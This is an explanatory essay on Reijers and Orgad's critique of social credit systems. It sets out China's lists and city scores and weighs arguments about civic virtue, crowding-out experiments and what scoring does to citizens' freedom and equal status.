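# Wessel Reijers and Liav Orgad on the ethics of social credit systems

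## The authors, their works and what they call a social credit system

A social credit system tracks what citizens do, rates them on it, and rewards or penalizes them according to the rating. The term comes from China, where the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan in 2014 for a national Social Credit System. Many Western politicians and newspapers took this to mean a single score for every citizen, and much of the alarm that followed was about surveillance. In three works between 2019 and 2022, Wessel Reijers, a philosopher of technology, and Liav Orgad, a scholar of citizenship law, asked what happens to citizenship when a state measures how good a citizen each person is and rewards or punishes them accordingly.

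### Three works

Reijers holds a doctorate in technology ethics from Dublin City University and does postdoctoral research in media studies at Paderborn University, according to TU Wien's short profile, *Wessel Reijers*. Orgad's posts in 2022 included ones at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and Reichman University in Israel. He directed Global Citizenship Governance, a project at the European University Institute in Florence funded by the European Research Council. Most of the project concerned naturalisation, the rules by which states turn migrants into citizens. The work on social credit falls under another of its six aims, which was to examine how technology can and should change the way states govern citizenship.

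Reijers (2019) opened the discussion in June with *How to Make the Perfect Citizen?*, an essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law. The philosopher Jens van 't Klooster replied with a defence of social credit, and about a dozen other scholars joined in. In November, Orgad and Reijers (2019) collected the essays in a working paper, *A Dystopian Future?* Each contributor signs their own essay, and the editors' arguments differ. Reijers argues that social credit systems tend towards dictatorship. Orgad, in the closing essay, compares China with the West and notes that the contributors could not agree even on what a social credit system is.

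The joint article that followed, Orgad and Reijers's *How to Make the Perfect Citizen?* (2021), kept the title of the first essay. In it they set out to describe social credit in China's public and private sectors, find standards that separate it from scoring in liberal democracies, and judge what it does to civic virtue and to the political role of the state. In the introduction, which the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer reprinted in *Liberal Democratic Engagement With Chinese Social Credit* (2022), they complain that research has largely ignored what new technologies do to citizenship as an institution. They call the result, citizenship under continuous measurement, feedback and incentives, "cybernetic citizenship". Primavera de Filippi, a researcher at France's National Center for Scientific Research, joined them for the third work, *The Rise of Cybernetic Citizenship* (2022), which builds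 a theory around that term with Chinese cities as the case.

### Reijers's definition

The 2019 essay defines a social credit system in three parts. The state or private firms use surveillance to trace what citizens do, the system gives citizens scores, and it steers their conduct with rewards or sanctions that depend on those scores. This alone would cover much of ordinary life, so Reijers adds two features that he thinks distinguish a social credit system from other scoring. First, the score draws on many kinds of behaviour and attaches to who someone is as a person who persists through time, in effect to their moral character. Second, it attaches to the person as a citizen, not merely as a driver or a customer. This connects unrelated parts of life, so that someone who jaywalks may find it harder to buy a train ticket.

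An Uber rating has all three parts of the definition on a small scale, since the company logs the rides, scores the passenger's conduct, and can refuse people whose score is too low. But it rates someone only as a passenger, on one kind of conduct, so it lacks both of the further features. Traffic penalty points also lack these features, although the state counts the points and can take away a licence. The points concern a person only as a driver, and in many countries they lapse.

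A criminal record is closer to a social credit system, and Reijers makes the comparison himself. A conviction stays with a person and affects how the public judges them as a citizen. But a criminal record has no score, and legal systems have reasons for keeping minor offences off it. Reijers worries that a social credit system extends the permanent record to everyday behaviour.

China's court blacklist is hard to fit under the definition. It lists people who could obey a judgment but refuse to, and its penalties extend well beyond the original wrong, to travel, housing and children's schooling. But a person is either on the list or off it, with no score, and is listed for only one kind of conduct, as a debtor in a particular case. On a strict reading, the blacklist is therefore not a social credit system, which is odd because it is the part of China's system that affects individuals most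 sharply. One could loosen "score" to "rating" and treat a blacklist as a rating with two values. The authors had moved that way by 2022, at least in wording, when Reijers and colleagues wrote that the Chinese system serves to "rate (and often score)" citizens.

### How the Chinese system works

The Social Credit System began as a plan for credit reporting. In the late 1990s China had no equivalent of the American system, and after a series of scandals people had little trust in the firms they dealt with. The Communist Party later broadened the plan from creditworthiness to trustworthiness in general. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, traces this change through the membership of the coordinating committee. It had 14 members in 2007, including the central bank, the finance ministry and the tax authority. In 2012 it grew to 35, and the new members included the Supreme People's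 Court and the Party's propaganda department.

The State Council's 2014 outline set the aims and left much of the rest to provinces and cities. Its examples of dishonesty include food-safety incidents, counterfeit goods, tax fraud and academic misconduct, but it gives no specific definition of social credit. Twenty provincial-level governments have since passed their own laws, by Kuo's count. These largely follow Shanghai's 2017 wording, which defines social credit as how far a person or organisation meets its legal and contractual obligations, a much narrower idea than moral character.

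The national system works in four steps. Every person and organisation has an 18-digit code, which for individuals is their identity-card number. Government agencies pool their records on a National Credit Information Sharing Platform, which opened in 2015 and held over ten billion entries by October 2022. The agencies place people and firms on blacklists for breaking trust or on redlists for keeping it. They also sign memoranda agreeing to penalise those on one another's blacklists, so a company blacklisted over tainted food may also struggle to get permission to trade securities. According to the official slogan, anyone dishonest in one area will face restrictions everywhere.

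The courts' list of judgment defaulters was the first to trigger these joint sanctions. People on it may not buy air tickets, first-class rail tickets, property or holidays, and their children may not attend private schools. Courts have also shamed defaulters by showing their names and photographs on buses and station screens. Some courts have arranged with telephone companies for callers to hear a message, instead of the ringing tone, that the person they are calling is a defaulter.

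Less of this is new law than the slogan suggests. The Chinese legal scholar Peng Chun analysed 41 of the central memoranda, and Kuo reports the results. Of 226 punishable behaviours, 214 were already against the law and the other 12 were breaches of contract. About 91% of the penalties repeated existing law or filled in its details. The other 9% created new rules, such as making absence from a blacklist a condition for certain permits. Central agencies concluded 51 memoranda in all before the practice gradually ended around 2018.

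Individuals are scored at the local level. By May 2019, at least 21 cities had schemes that give residents points for keeping trust, deduct points for breaking it, and rank residents by their total. The behaviours scored vary by city. Residents can lose points for leaving rubbish in a hallway, for example, or gain them for helping the elderly or giving blood. A high total may bring easier access to jobs or public services.

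The best-known private score, Alibaba's Sesame Credit, had no link to the state's sharing platform. It used payment history, personal character and social relations, and rewarded high scorers with benefits such as discounts on phone rates. The authorities eventually refused the firms running private scores licences for credit reporting, and in 2018 set up a public-private company, Baihang Credit, which Reijers and colleagues expected to become the central scoring agency.

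### Daum's objection

In the 2019 debate Jeremy Daum, of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, doubted that any of this matched Reijers's definition. He argued that neither the 2014 outline nor any other high-level legal authority mentions a social credit score. He described what Reijers calls tracing as mainly the pooling of records that government offices already hold, such as permits, licences and administrative penalties. Regulators rank companies, he said, but only within a single industry. The city schemes deduct points for breaking the law, and in his view the consequences are slight compared with existing legal penalties. A drunk driver, for example, has more to fear from the conviction than from the lost points. Daum added that most citizens have never noticed the schemes.

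Jiahong Chen, then a research fellow at the University of Nottingham, helps to explain how the confusion arose by distinguishing, in the same collection, between measures that use lists and measures that use scores. The 2014 outline and a 2016 State Council opinion contain no scores and deal overwhelmingly with lists. The courts started using lists early because China had no personal insolvency law and no offence of contempt of court, and judges needed a way to put pressure on people who would not pay. A court list is at least arguably under judicial control, applies to serious and wilful disobedience, and involves no opaque algorithm. Local officials introduced scores, turning a central policy for punishing offences into one for encouraging good behaviour without instruction from above. Chen concludes that lists and scores need separate justifications, but not that lists are harmless or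 even different in essence from scores.

Daum is right about the facts, and Reijers's picture of a government giving each citizen a score was wrong. How much this damages the argument depends on what the definition is for. Reijers asks what a social credit system would do to its citizens, in China or anywhere else, and a few real instances are enough for that question. The city schemes come close. Daum's point that they penalise only breaches of the law doesn't account for the points they add. A scheme that awards points for volunteering or giving blood, which no law requires, is hard to describe except as rating people as citizens. Reijers still cannot treat China as a country that already has such a system.

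### The passport analogy

The authors gradually conceded that China has no single social credit system. In the introduction of 2021 they ask the reader to imagine a world in which everyone is publicly ranked, then admit that one "cannot speak yet" of a single system in China. They also report that the government meant to have a comprehensive system covering all citizens by the end of that year, which it did not achieve. In 2022 Reijers and colleagues state outright that there is no master score. They describe a fragmented, decentralised network of initiatives that work better in some places than in others, and they reject the comparison with "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which citizens rate one another by phone.

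Reijers and Orgad also offer a reply, drawn from the sociologist John Torpey's history of the passport. They take it to show that a technical tendency may start out fractured and ineffective and still move towards consolidation. The argument is weak, because one success is little evidence of how often loose administrative projects consolidate, and people rarely write histories of those that fell apart. But it yields a prediction, and enough time has passed to check it.

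The main evidence is the *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), a set of 23 measures that the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in March 2025. The passport analogy fits the measures on data rather well. Agencies are to share data by default, with the national platform as the hub. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, is to compile complete credit records. New blacklists are to cover the property market, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts. But eleven years after the outline, the commission still complained of inconsistent rules and insufficient sharing of information, according to the Chinese government's English summary.

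The measures treat individuals differently. Localities and departments may evaluate people's credit and consider the result when deciding whom to reward, but the measures provide for no penalties on that basis. They also forbid the use of private information or information unrelated to credit. Any penalty that takes away rights or adds obligations must rest on national law, administrative regulations or local regulations. Including local regulations leaves a fair amount of room for penalties, since some local legislatures can supply their own legal basis.

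The same document calls for a single procedure for credit repair. Once people have corrected the breach and completed the process, officials should promptly stop publishing the record, take them off the list and lift the penalties. This complicates Reijers's idea that the score attaches to who someone is over time, because a mark that people can remove is hard to call a lasting judgment of their character, though the document does not show how easily people get off the lists in practice.

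There is no national statute, which would be the clearest sign of consolidation. The government published a draft for comment in November 2022, which by Kuo's reading still lacked a clear definition of social credit, and the 2025 measures call for the law's enactment. NPC Observer's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. That April, a spokesperson for the national legislature previewed a plan of 34 bills for the year, plus some backup projects. The social credit law is not among the bills named in the preview, which Changhao gives in *2025 Recording & Review Report*, but it could still be one of the backup projects.

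Unified rating is coming sooner for companies than for citizens. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports that the State Council's general office announced a framework in spring 2026 for the comprehensive evaluation of corporate credit, with common rules for public credit evaluation, partly to help smaller firms borrow. No comparable framework has appeared for citizens. Suzhou dropped one of its citizen codes after public criticism, and the 2025 measures contain no plan to merge the remaining city scores into a national one. The closest provision encourages regions to recognise one another's credit evaluations, but does not specify whether these are evaluations of people or of firms.

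Backer, who published the 2025 text with an English translation, thinks that rival agencies defeated the original plan by fighting over who would control the data, penalties and rewards. But Backer does not think the ambition has ended. In Backer's view, the parts are now developing separately, within the law and under the agencies that own them, and the Party may join them up later. This is close to what the authors meant by the passport. So far, though, only the record-keeping has consolidated. The personal scores that best fit Reijers's definition remain local, and central policy now steers them towards rewards.

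## Whether scoring citizens can make them virtuous

China's planners wanted citizens to do more than obey the law. The State Council's 2014 outline, quoted in Orgad and Reijers's collection of the 2019 debate, aimed to raise "the honest mentality and credit levels of the entire society". The project fitted a doctrine of "governing by virtue" that Jiang Zemin, then the Communist Party's general secretary, put forward in 2001. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, describes the logic as a technocratic fix, in which the right algorithms can engineer good citizens.

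The ambition to make citizens virtuous also exists outside China. In political philosophy, republicans (unrelated to the American party) hold that a free state depends on the civic virtue of its citizens and should help to cultivate it, so they can't dismiss social credit merely because the state is trying to improve people. Liberals have mostly left character to private life, apart from some civic education. Reijers accepts that social credit resembles republican thought, but argues that scoring does not produce virtue.

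### The arguments from Aristotle and Arendt

Reijers's 2019 essay contains two separate arguments. One comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, in which Reijers finds three ultimate goods that people aim at: pleasure, honour and *eudaimonia*, or flourishing.

1. Pleasure depends on something outside the person, such as food, and honour depends on other people's approval. Only action aimed at *eudaimonia* achieves its aim in the acting, as people attain courage by acting courageously.
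2. Virtue is the disposition to aim at *eudaimonia*, and not at anything external such as money or reputation.
3. A score offers external goods. It brings honour, such as the best score in the neighbourhood, and pleasure or pain, such as a discount or a place on a blacklist.
4. So a social credit system does not cultivate virtue.

The other argument draws on *The Human Condition* (1958) by the political theorist Hannah Arendt.

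5. Citizens act virtuously when they distinguish themselves in public, by doing something exceptional that others could not have expected.
6. No fixed standard based on past, generic behaviour can measure such action.
7. To score citizens, officials need a catalogue, drawn up in advance, of conduct that they expect and can observe.
8. So a social credit system promotes conformity and demotes civic virtue.

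Officials can include giving to charity in the catalogue, for example, because they can foresee and count it, but nobody stands out as a citizen by doing it. John Cheney-Lippold, who teaches digital studies at the University of Michigan, adds in the same debate that virtue that leaves no data will count for little or nothing. Under such a system, people might gain points for buying vegetables but not for smiling at a stranger.

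Both conclusions go further than their premises. The argument from Aristotle shows that someone who helps a neighbour for the points is not acting virtuously on that occasion, but the same person may still come to help for a better reason. As for the argument from Arendt, a city that gives no points for exceptional acts discourages them only if points matter so much that people have no energy for anything else. Reijers expects points to matter that much, because people who depend on a score have to keep working for it.

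The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. Arendt's citizens act in front of others and want to stand out, which looks a lot like wanting honour, and the argument from Aristotle classes honour as external. Unexpectedness is also a strange test for trustworthiness, the virtue the Chinese outline emphasises most. We trust people largely because we know what they will do, as when a lender expects a borrower to repay. At best, Arendt describes one of several kinds of civic virtue.

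### Excellence and effectiveness

Reijers and colleagues improved the argument in 2022 by dividing civic virtue into effectiveness and excellence. Effectiveness means doing what institutions need from a citizen, such as paying taxes, and external goods like money and reputation are enough to motivate it. Excellence belongs to democratic political life, in which people speak and act together, and must be motivated from within. They rely here on the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between goods internal and external to a practice. In his example, a chess player can win money or fame in many other ways, but can gain the particular skill and imagination of chess only by playing it.

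In this version of the objection, scoring may make citizens more effective, but officials who rely on scores stop looking for anything else. They record whether people pay their bills on time and ignore whether those people are disposed to pay. Because the measures come from existing norms, they favour compliance over new political projects. Institutions then misjudge who the good citizens are, and value the conformist above the vigilant citizen who challenges them.

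Suppose a resident spends a year complaining to the city about a factory that sells tainted food. Nothing in the tax or court records counts in this person's favour, and a neighbour who gives blood and never complains has a higher score. Yet tainted food is one of the scandals the 2014 outline was meant to stop. The example doesn't depend on Arendt's demanding idea of distinction, since almost any view of citizenship allows for people who report wrongdoing. A city could award points for exposing officials, but those same officials would then decide which exposures deserved points.

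Real scores can be even further from virtue. Suzhou never published the formula for its Fragrans Score, which it mainly uses to reward trustworthy people. According to Reijers and colleagues, the inputs seem to include age, marital status and health alongside volunteering and criminal records. Because age is not conduct, this score is only loosely linked even to good behaviour.

The joint article on the "perfect citizen" adds an objection from Kant. In its introduction, Orgad and Reijers write that the new forms of governance undermine the idea that people are ends in themselves and not merely means to public goods. In the abstract of a 2020 draft, they apply this to virtue, arguing that the Chinese system makes civic virtue an instrument in both its content (what counts as virtue) and its form (how the state cultivates it).

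Usefulness to the state can't be the whole objection, though, because liberals also tend to value civic virtue for sustaining the liberal state, as Reijers and colleagues admitted in 2022. They replied that social credit makes virtue *only* an instrument, so that it serves the community's external well-being and no longer the citizen's own happiness. That seems right about a resident who acts purely for points, but less clearly right about someone who starts visiting the old man next door for points and finds after a few visits that they like him.

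### Jack and Jill

Jelena Džankić, a citizenship researcher at the European University Institute, tests the idea on two imaginary people who live under a fixed list of scored deeds. Jack is out for a walk when he sees an elderly woman across the street having a heart attack. Helping her would earn him no points, and he would lose some for crossing illegally to reach her, so he still counts as a perfect citizen only if he keeps walking. Jill is a taxi driver who doesn't much like her job and loses points because she is often rude to passengers. She also counts as a perfect citizen, because she gives blood, knowing that it will make up for the lost points.

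Jack's case is less damaging than it first looks. A city could award points for rescues or cancel deductions in an emergency. Jack would also risk a fine for jaywalking in many countries without social credit. If he crosses anyway, his motive is clearer, since nobody can suspect him of doing it for the points.

The case does show the problem with rating acts apart from their circumstances. Cheung and Chen, in *From Datafication to Data State*, count "decontextualized evaluation of individuals" among the inherent defects of the Chinese system. A police officer who stops Jack can listen to his explanation, but when the deduction is automatic, he has to appeal afterwards, if he can. Džankić also imagines the penalty affecting other parts of Jack's life, so that he can't travel to see relatives, pays 30 per cent more for electricity and fails to get a loan. Someone penalized in this way may well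 hesitate in a similar situation.

Jill's case is harder to repair. Her blood is as useful to a patient as anyone else's, so the scheme does some good, but nobody could learn much about her character from her total. Since all her points go into one account, those she earns by giving blood offset her rudeness. Primavera de Filippi argues more generally that people who have stored up enough credit can use it to offset harmful acts, and may feel entitled to commit them. They might even do wrong to earn points, for instance by lying to their peers to be chosen for community service.

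Ordinary law, by contrast, does not let a motorist cancel a speeding fine by giving blood. Under the Civilization Code that Suzhou announced and then abandoned, a driver would have lost 50 points for running a red light and 100 for driving drunk, which comes close to setting how many points' worth of good deeds would make up for each offence. A city could keep separate scores for different parts of life, so that good deeds in one could not offset offences in another. But it would then no longer be rating the whole citizen, which is what makes a scheme social credit on Reijers's definition.

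### Whether virtue is ever disinterested

Alberto Romele, a philosopher at Lille Catholic University, argues against the premise that virtue aims at nothing external. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, he holds that no action is disinterested. People join a social game because they believe it is worth playing, and the virtuous are those who play best by its implicit rules. Westerners learn their rules from a tradition that admires standing out. Romele thinks social credit works the same way, except that it starts from social convention, and that it scandalises Westerners because it exposes an illusion about their freedom.

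But being interested in a game is not the same as playing it for a prize. Romele says that this interest is not cold calculation and that players end up forgetting that the game is a game. Someone who has reached that point with honesty hands in a lost wallet and thinks no more about it, rather than checking their score afterward. So the premise from Aristotle still holds, provided that "external" means outside the practice and does not rule out every kind of interest.

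Romele does more harm to the argument from Arendt. If people have to learn to admire distinction, a society that teaches harmony still produces virtue, though not the kind Arendt admired. Reijers partly concedes this at the end of the 2019 essay, where he allows that Western political philosophy may be incompatible in some respects with Confucian thought.

Reijers later weakened the premise about reputation. His 2023 article *Technology and Civic Virtue* proposes a pluralist account, in which citizens build reputations with one another, cultivate internal goods and achieve excellence in public. In a 2024 lecture, *Civic Virtue and Digital Technology*, he explains the part about reputation with the philosopher Philip Pettit's "intangible hand", the idea that people behave well partly because others will think well of them, without anyone deliberately steering them.

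Trustworthiness towards neighbours and creditors seems to be the sort of virtue that people learn through reputation. If so, Reijers cannot object to a score on the ground that reputation is external to all virtue. He can still object that officials who run a score are steering people on purpose, an objection he makes to online reputation systems in the lecture. He treats social credit differently, as a failed attempt at civic education. In his view, it pursues external goods, derives from shared rules rather than standards of excellence, and risks producing conformism.

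### Scores without a catalogue

Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, legal scholars at the University of Bologna and the European University Institute, think that whether scoring breeds conformity depends on the method. People can keep improving their school results, response times and users' ratings, so scores based on these measures may encourage excellence, though by established criteria. With users' ratings, a passenger can also give a driver five stars for a kindness that the taxi company had not listed.

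Reijers's premise that officials need a catalogue of expected conduct is therefore true of the Chinese city schemes, which list good and bad deeds, but not of scoring in general. Still, even an open-ended scale fixes in advance what people will compete at. A pupil can earn marks for an essay better than any examiner expected, but not for organising a protest against the exam, and political action in Arendt's sense is closer to the protest.

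Lagioia and Sartor don't recommend such scales for citizens. Rankings make people put too much effort into getting ahead of one another, and those who fall behind may lose self-esteem or give up. Lagioia and Sartor also fear that pervasive scoring would crowd out moral choice, which on their Kantian view requires the possibility of acting immorally. But criminal law also penalizes wrongdoing, and people who live under it still make moral choices. Their objection must therefore depend on how much of life the scoring covers and how far it changes people's reasons for acting.

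### Habits that begin with a reward

In the 2019 essay, Reijers does not answer an objection drawn from Aristotle himself. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts, and that lawgivers make citizens good by forming their habits. Learners can't yet act for the right reason, because that is part of what they are learning.

MacIntyre describes a child who has no interest in chess but loves sweets. An adult offers the child sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as the sweets are the child's only reason to play, the child has no reason not to cheat. But the adult hopes the child will come to care about what chess itself has to offer. Points for visiting the elderly might work in the same way.

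They might, but the adult in the story can watch for the change and then stop handing out sweets. City officials see only that the visit took place, and they never stop awarding points. This is a reason to doubt that social credit would form good habits, but it doesn't prove that it couldn't. Reijers's conclusion also depends on people who start for the points mostly carrying on for the points, which philosophy alone can't show.

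### What rewards do to people's motives

Economists have studied a stronger possibility, that rewards drive out good motives people already had. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested this in Sweden with blood donation, for which Chinese cities give points. They asked some people to become donors without payment, offered others 50 kronor (about $7), and let a third group choose between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to charity. Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent when offered payment, and 53 per cent when they could give the money to charity. Among men the payment made no significant difference.

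Penalties can have a similar effect. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed high. This counts against the hope that people will keep a good habit once the incentive has gone, since here the incentive seems to have damaged the habit.

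*To incentivize or not* (2022) comes somewhat closer to social credit. It reports an experiment in which people could earn blockchain-based tokens for sharing information. The tokens had both positive and negative effects on what people shared, including crowding-out, and the paper concludes that the results cast doubt on the assumptions of social credit systems.

Ratings can improve conduct. Shalin (2019), in *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, used a laboratory version of the trust game, in which one player hands something of value to another and relies on that person to return a fair share. Showing players their partner's trust score improved cooperation as much as showing them the partner's identity. But the experiment measured only what players sent and returned, so it could not distinguish those who cooperated to protect a score from those who cooperated out of decency.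 Reijers and colleagues raise the same difficulty about scoring citizens.

None of these experiments placed people under a social credit system, where the reward is a standing that may stay with them for years. The International Policy Digest opinion piece *More is at Stake than just Privacy in China's Social Credit System* argues that a comprehensive scheme would change behaviour even if it crowded out good motives. If jaywalking determined whether your child got into a good school, you would stop jaywalking. People would then try to game the system, and they would be reliable wherever the state could watch them but might not be elsewhere.

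That prediction assumes very high stakes. The stakes in the Chinese city schemes are low if Jeremy Daum is right that the consequences are slight and most residents have never noticed them. The payment in the Swedish experiment was also small, not enough to attract many new donors but enough to discourage some women from donating. A modest scheme that gives points for blood donation or volunteering could therefore reduce the number of good deeds, at least among people who would have done them anyway. The danger is smaller with debtors who refuse to pay a court judgment, because they have shown little goodwill that a penalty could weaken.

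## What scoring does to citizens' freedom and equal status

Even if points did make people better, Reijers would object that they make people less free. In his 2019 essay, he argues that a social credit system tends towards a digital dictatorship rather than a digital republic. He thinks the Chinese government's human rights record is terrible, but he sets it aside because his claim is about scoring itself. In the later articles, he and his co-authors developed this claim into a theory of how citizenship changes when governments manage it by measurement and feedback.

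### Labour and mastery

Reijers uses "dictatorship" to mean the rule of a master over slaves. Slaves are unfree, on this account, because they must labour to live and have no place in the public realm, where citizens speak and act together. He takes the idea of labour from Arendt, who defines it as the endless work of producing and consuming what life requires. A social credit system ties civic conduct to these necessities, so that what people write in an online discussion may affect whether they can buy a train ticket. Each scored act remains voluntary, since nobody has to give to a particular charity, but people can't safely ignore their total score. They end up doing civic things for the same reason they go to work, and the more they have to think about the score, the less free they are to take part in politics.

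Something like this has happened to public servants in Meritown, a pseudonym for a Chinese city that Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied between 2019 and 2022. SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, summarises their findings in *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*. Every adult in Meritown has a score, and public servants must earn bonus points each year to remain eligible for promotion. Since 2020 they could earn these points only by volunteering, so volunteering has in effect become part of the job. The argument is much weaker for most people in China, because few know of a local score, let alone depend on one.

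Reijers then compares the ruler to a craftsman who has full control over the materials, the tools and the purpose of the finished object. Plato described the ideal statesman this way. Reijers thinks officials who run a social credit system likewise treat citizens as material for an end already fixed, which in China is social order and the power of the Communist Party. A factory owner also uses people for a purpose, but workers are free of the owner once they go home, whereas people remain citizens all day.

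It is hard to conclude from this that social credit is a dictatorship, since any government that deters speeding with fines also uses people's fears to produce order. Reijers also allows that the ruler may be a collective, so an elected council would count as a dictatorship even if residents had voted for the scheme and could vote to end it. Such a council might treat some residents badly, but calling it a dictatorship uses the word too broadly. Reijers says that a scheme is less of a problem if it covers few activities or rates people only as road users, which suggests that the danger depends on how much of life officials score and what consequences they attach to the scores.

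### From the craftsman to the pilot

The later articles replace the image of the craftsman with one from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others developed after the Second World War. Cybernetics is the study of systems that, like a thermostat, sense their surroundings, compare what they find with a goal and correct the difference. The name comes from *kybernetes*, the Greek word for a ship's pilot. In *The rise of cybernetic citizenship*, Reijers and colleagues trace the comparison between steering and governing back to Plato, who wanted experts at the helm, and to Aristotle, who likened citizens to sailors with different jobs but a common task, the safety of the voyage.

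The pilot is a better comparison than the craftsman because a pilot has to keep correcting for wind and current, while wood stays as it was cut. Officials who score citizens likewise don't need full control over them. They only need to notice when people depart from the desired behavior and penalize them for it.

Reijers and colleagues describe three changes that follow when a state governs citizenship in this way. The first is to the space of citizenship, in which people become nodes in a network. This happened in the pandemic, when people had to check in digitally at public places so that health authorities could trace them. Once people are connected, officials can link each recorded act to a goal. For example, donating to charity may help someone onto a redlist because Party officials have decided that donations serve their aims.

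Scoring also changes the role of time in citizenship, because what people may do comes to depend on records of their past and predictions about their future. When a tax officer sends back a faulty return, the officer learns something about the taxpayer, and the taxpayer learns how to file correctly. An algorithm can use years of returns to estimate how likely someone is to file correctly next time. Costica Dumbrava, a citizenship scholar who took part in the 2019 debate, warns that even if a court strikes an old conviction from someone's record, data about the person's birthplace and schooling remain. He also warns that the algorithm may treat people as risky because of what statistically similar people have done.

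Finally, citizens and institutions deal with each other through metrics. These must be standardised so that agencies can use each other's figures, and they influence conduct only when someone attaches incentives to them. In this way, officials come to value effectiveness over excellence, which is the part of the theory that concerns virtue.

The concept is very broad. Reijers and colleagues apply it to tax-risk models, vaccination passes and the cameras that Shenzhen has used to shame jaywalkers, most of which do not rate anyone as a citizen. China's court blacklist is hardly cybernetic, since officials enter debtors' names and the list does not predict what those debtors will do. The spread of sensors and databases is therefore weak evidence that states are starting to score citizens. At most, it shows that scoring them would be easier than before.

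### Rights that depend on conduct

The first of two relevant shifts is from rights to ends. Citizens ordinarily have rights without first having to serve the government's ends. Arendt compared the legal framework of public life to a city wall, which makes room for people to act without telling them what to do. Reijers and colleagues argue that under cybernetic citizenship, people get access to some rights only to the extent that their conduct serves the government's ends.

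Reijers and colleagues compare social credit scoring to personalised pricing, in which a seller bases the price on a customer's location, computer and past searches. Some people defend this as fairer than a single price because it treats customers according to their means and needs. Reijers and colleagues reply that treating citizens this way would make their equality depend on how each of them behaves. Two people might have the same political rights on paper, but one might have too low a score to exercise them.

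How serious this is depends on what is at stake. A city that gives volunteers a discount on bus fares has not taken away anyone's rights. But under some local schemes, the political scientist Genia Kostka reports in Good Authority's *What do people in China think about ‘social credit’ monitoring?* (2019), people judged untrustworthy might be barred from public-sector jobs or from applying for government benefits. Even a scheme that only gives rewards can disadvantage people when the rewards are scarce. If a school has a hundred places and points help to decide who gets them, extra points for one child's family make it harder for other children to get in.

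Meritown shows that a common scale does not guarantee equal treatment. According to SCCEI, Meritown's rules expose rural residents to more penalties than urban residents and give them far fewer ways to earn points. Government employees can earn rewards for more kinds of conduct than ordinary residents, but their supervisors also watch them more closely, even for playing cards at work.

### A status that people must keep earning

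The second shift is from status to process. Someone who becomes a citizen normally remains one for life and does not have to earn or deserve the status. This security lets people take political risks without losing their rights for annoying the government. Reijers and colleagues argue that cybernetic citizenship replaces this security with a standing that depends on past conduct and is always open to correction. Keeping that standing is a kind of labour that never ends, which is a more careful version of the 2019 argument.

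Orgad and Reijers use "citizenship" to mean membership of a political community and being under its jurisdiction, as they explain in the introduction that appears in *Liberal Democratic Engagement With Chinese Social Credit*. They argue that scoring makes the content of this membership conditional, meaning the services, opportunities and freedoms that citizens can count on. The claim would be false of citizenship in the legal sense, since nobody in China loses their nationality over a low score.

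Democracies also take rights away from people who break the law, and a prisoner loses more than anyone does through a social credit score. The difference is supposed to be the rule of law, under which even rulers must follow rules that are public, clear, stable and not retroactive, and anyone facing punishment gets a fair procedure. Rulers who merely rule *by* law use it to command others. Reijers and colleagues think that scoring escapes these limits because it need not rest on law at all. Suzhou's formula, for example, is unpublished, and residents can't obey or contest a rule they have never seen.

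In the 2019 debate, de Filippi added that a low score can penalise the same wrong many times. Someone might lose access to a visa, a mortgage, fast trains and a good private school all at once, which de Filippi considers contrary to the principle that nobody should be punished twice for one offence. Yet several penalties for one offence don't always breach that principle, since a court may fine a drunk driver and also take away the licence. The court decides on both penalties together and can consider whether the total is excessive, but nobody does this when a bank, a school and a railway each act on the same score. Few judges would punish bad driving by denying the driver a loan, but a man in Yiwu, a city in Zhejiang province, told the Los Angeles Times (*China’s trial program to rate citizens on public behavior*, 2019) that a bank had refused him one because a traffic officer had taken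 three points off his score for failing to give way to pedestrians.

De Filippi also objected that people had no specific appeal procedure and that scores punished lawful conduct. Practice varies on both points. Residents of Meritown can appeal online, but about a third of the offences in its rules were not covered by existing law. By contrast, nearly all the conduct punishable under the central agencies' memoranda was already illegal.

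### Suzhou's two schemes

Suzhou, a wealthy city near Shanghai, ran two schemes. One, the Fragrans Score, also called Osmanthus after the city's emblem, went almost unnoticed, and the other lasted three days. Under the Fragrans Score, everyone starts with 100 points and can rise to 200. High scorers can get free park access, better library services and cheaper public transport, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Burgeoning Social Credit System Stirs Controversy* (2019).

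The Los Angeles Times found that few residents had heard of the scheme. One woman who volunteered for about 24 hours a week didn't know she had 123 points until reporters told her. In August 2018 the scheme covered about 13 million people, and more than 11 million of them still had exactly 100 points. Only 4,731 had fewer, and all of them had defaulted on loans or disobeyed court rulings. Just 30 of the city's 70 departments were sending data directly to the platform, and they were arguing over who should pay for the rewards.

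More than four-fifths of the city had the same score, so it barely ranked people and steered almost no one, and nobody was working for it. The figures fit the admission by Reijers and colleagues that their model is "not yet fully applicable". They fit less well with the theory Reijers and colleagues set out to extend, the sociologist Marion Fourcade's *Ordinal citizenship* (2021), which concerns how new technologies measure and rank citizens. In a reply to commentators, Fourcade describes an emerging politics in which people's inclusion depends on how desirable someone has ranked the patterns in their data. Joppke (2021), in *From Liberal to Neoliberal Citizenship*, treats this ranking as part of a wider change that ties social benefits, and even naturalisation, to individual merit. Reijers and colleagues answer that their own concept belongs to no one ideology, since liberal and communist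 states have both embraced cybernetics. That answer helps with China, where a ruling party sets the goals, but it doesn't resolve the problem that this score did little to rank or steer people.

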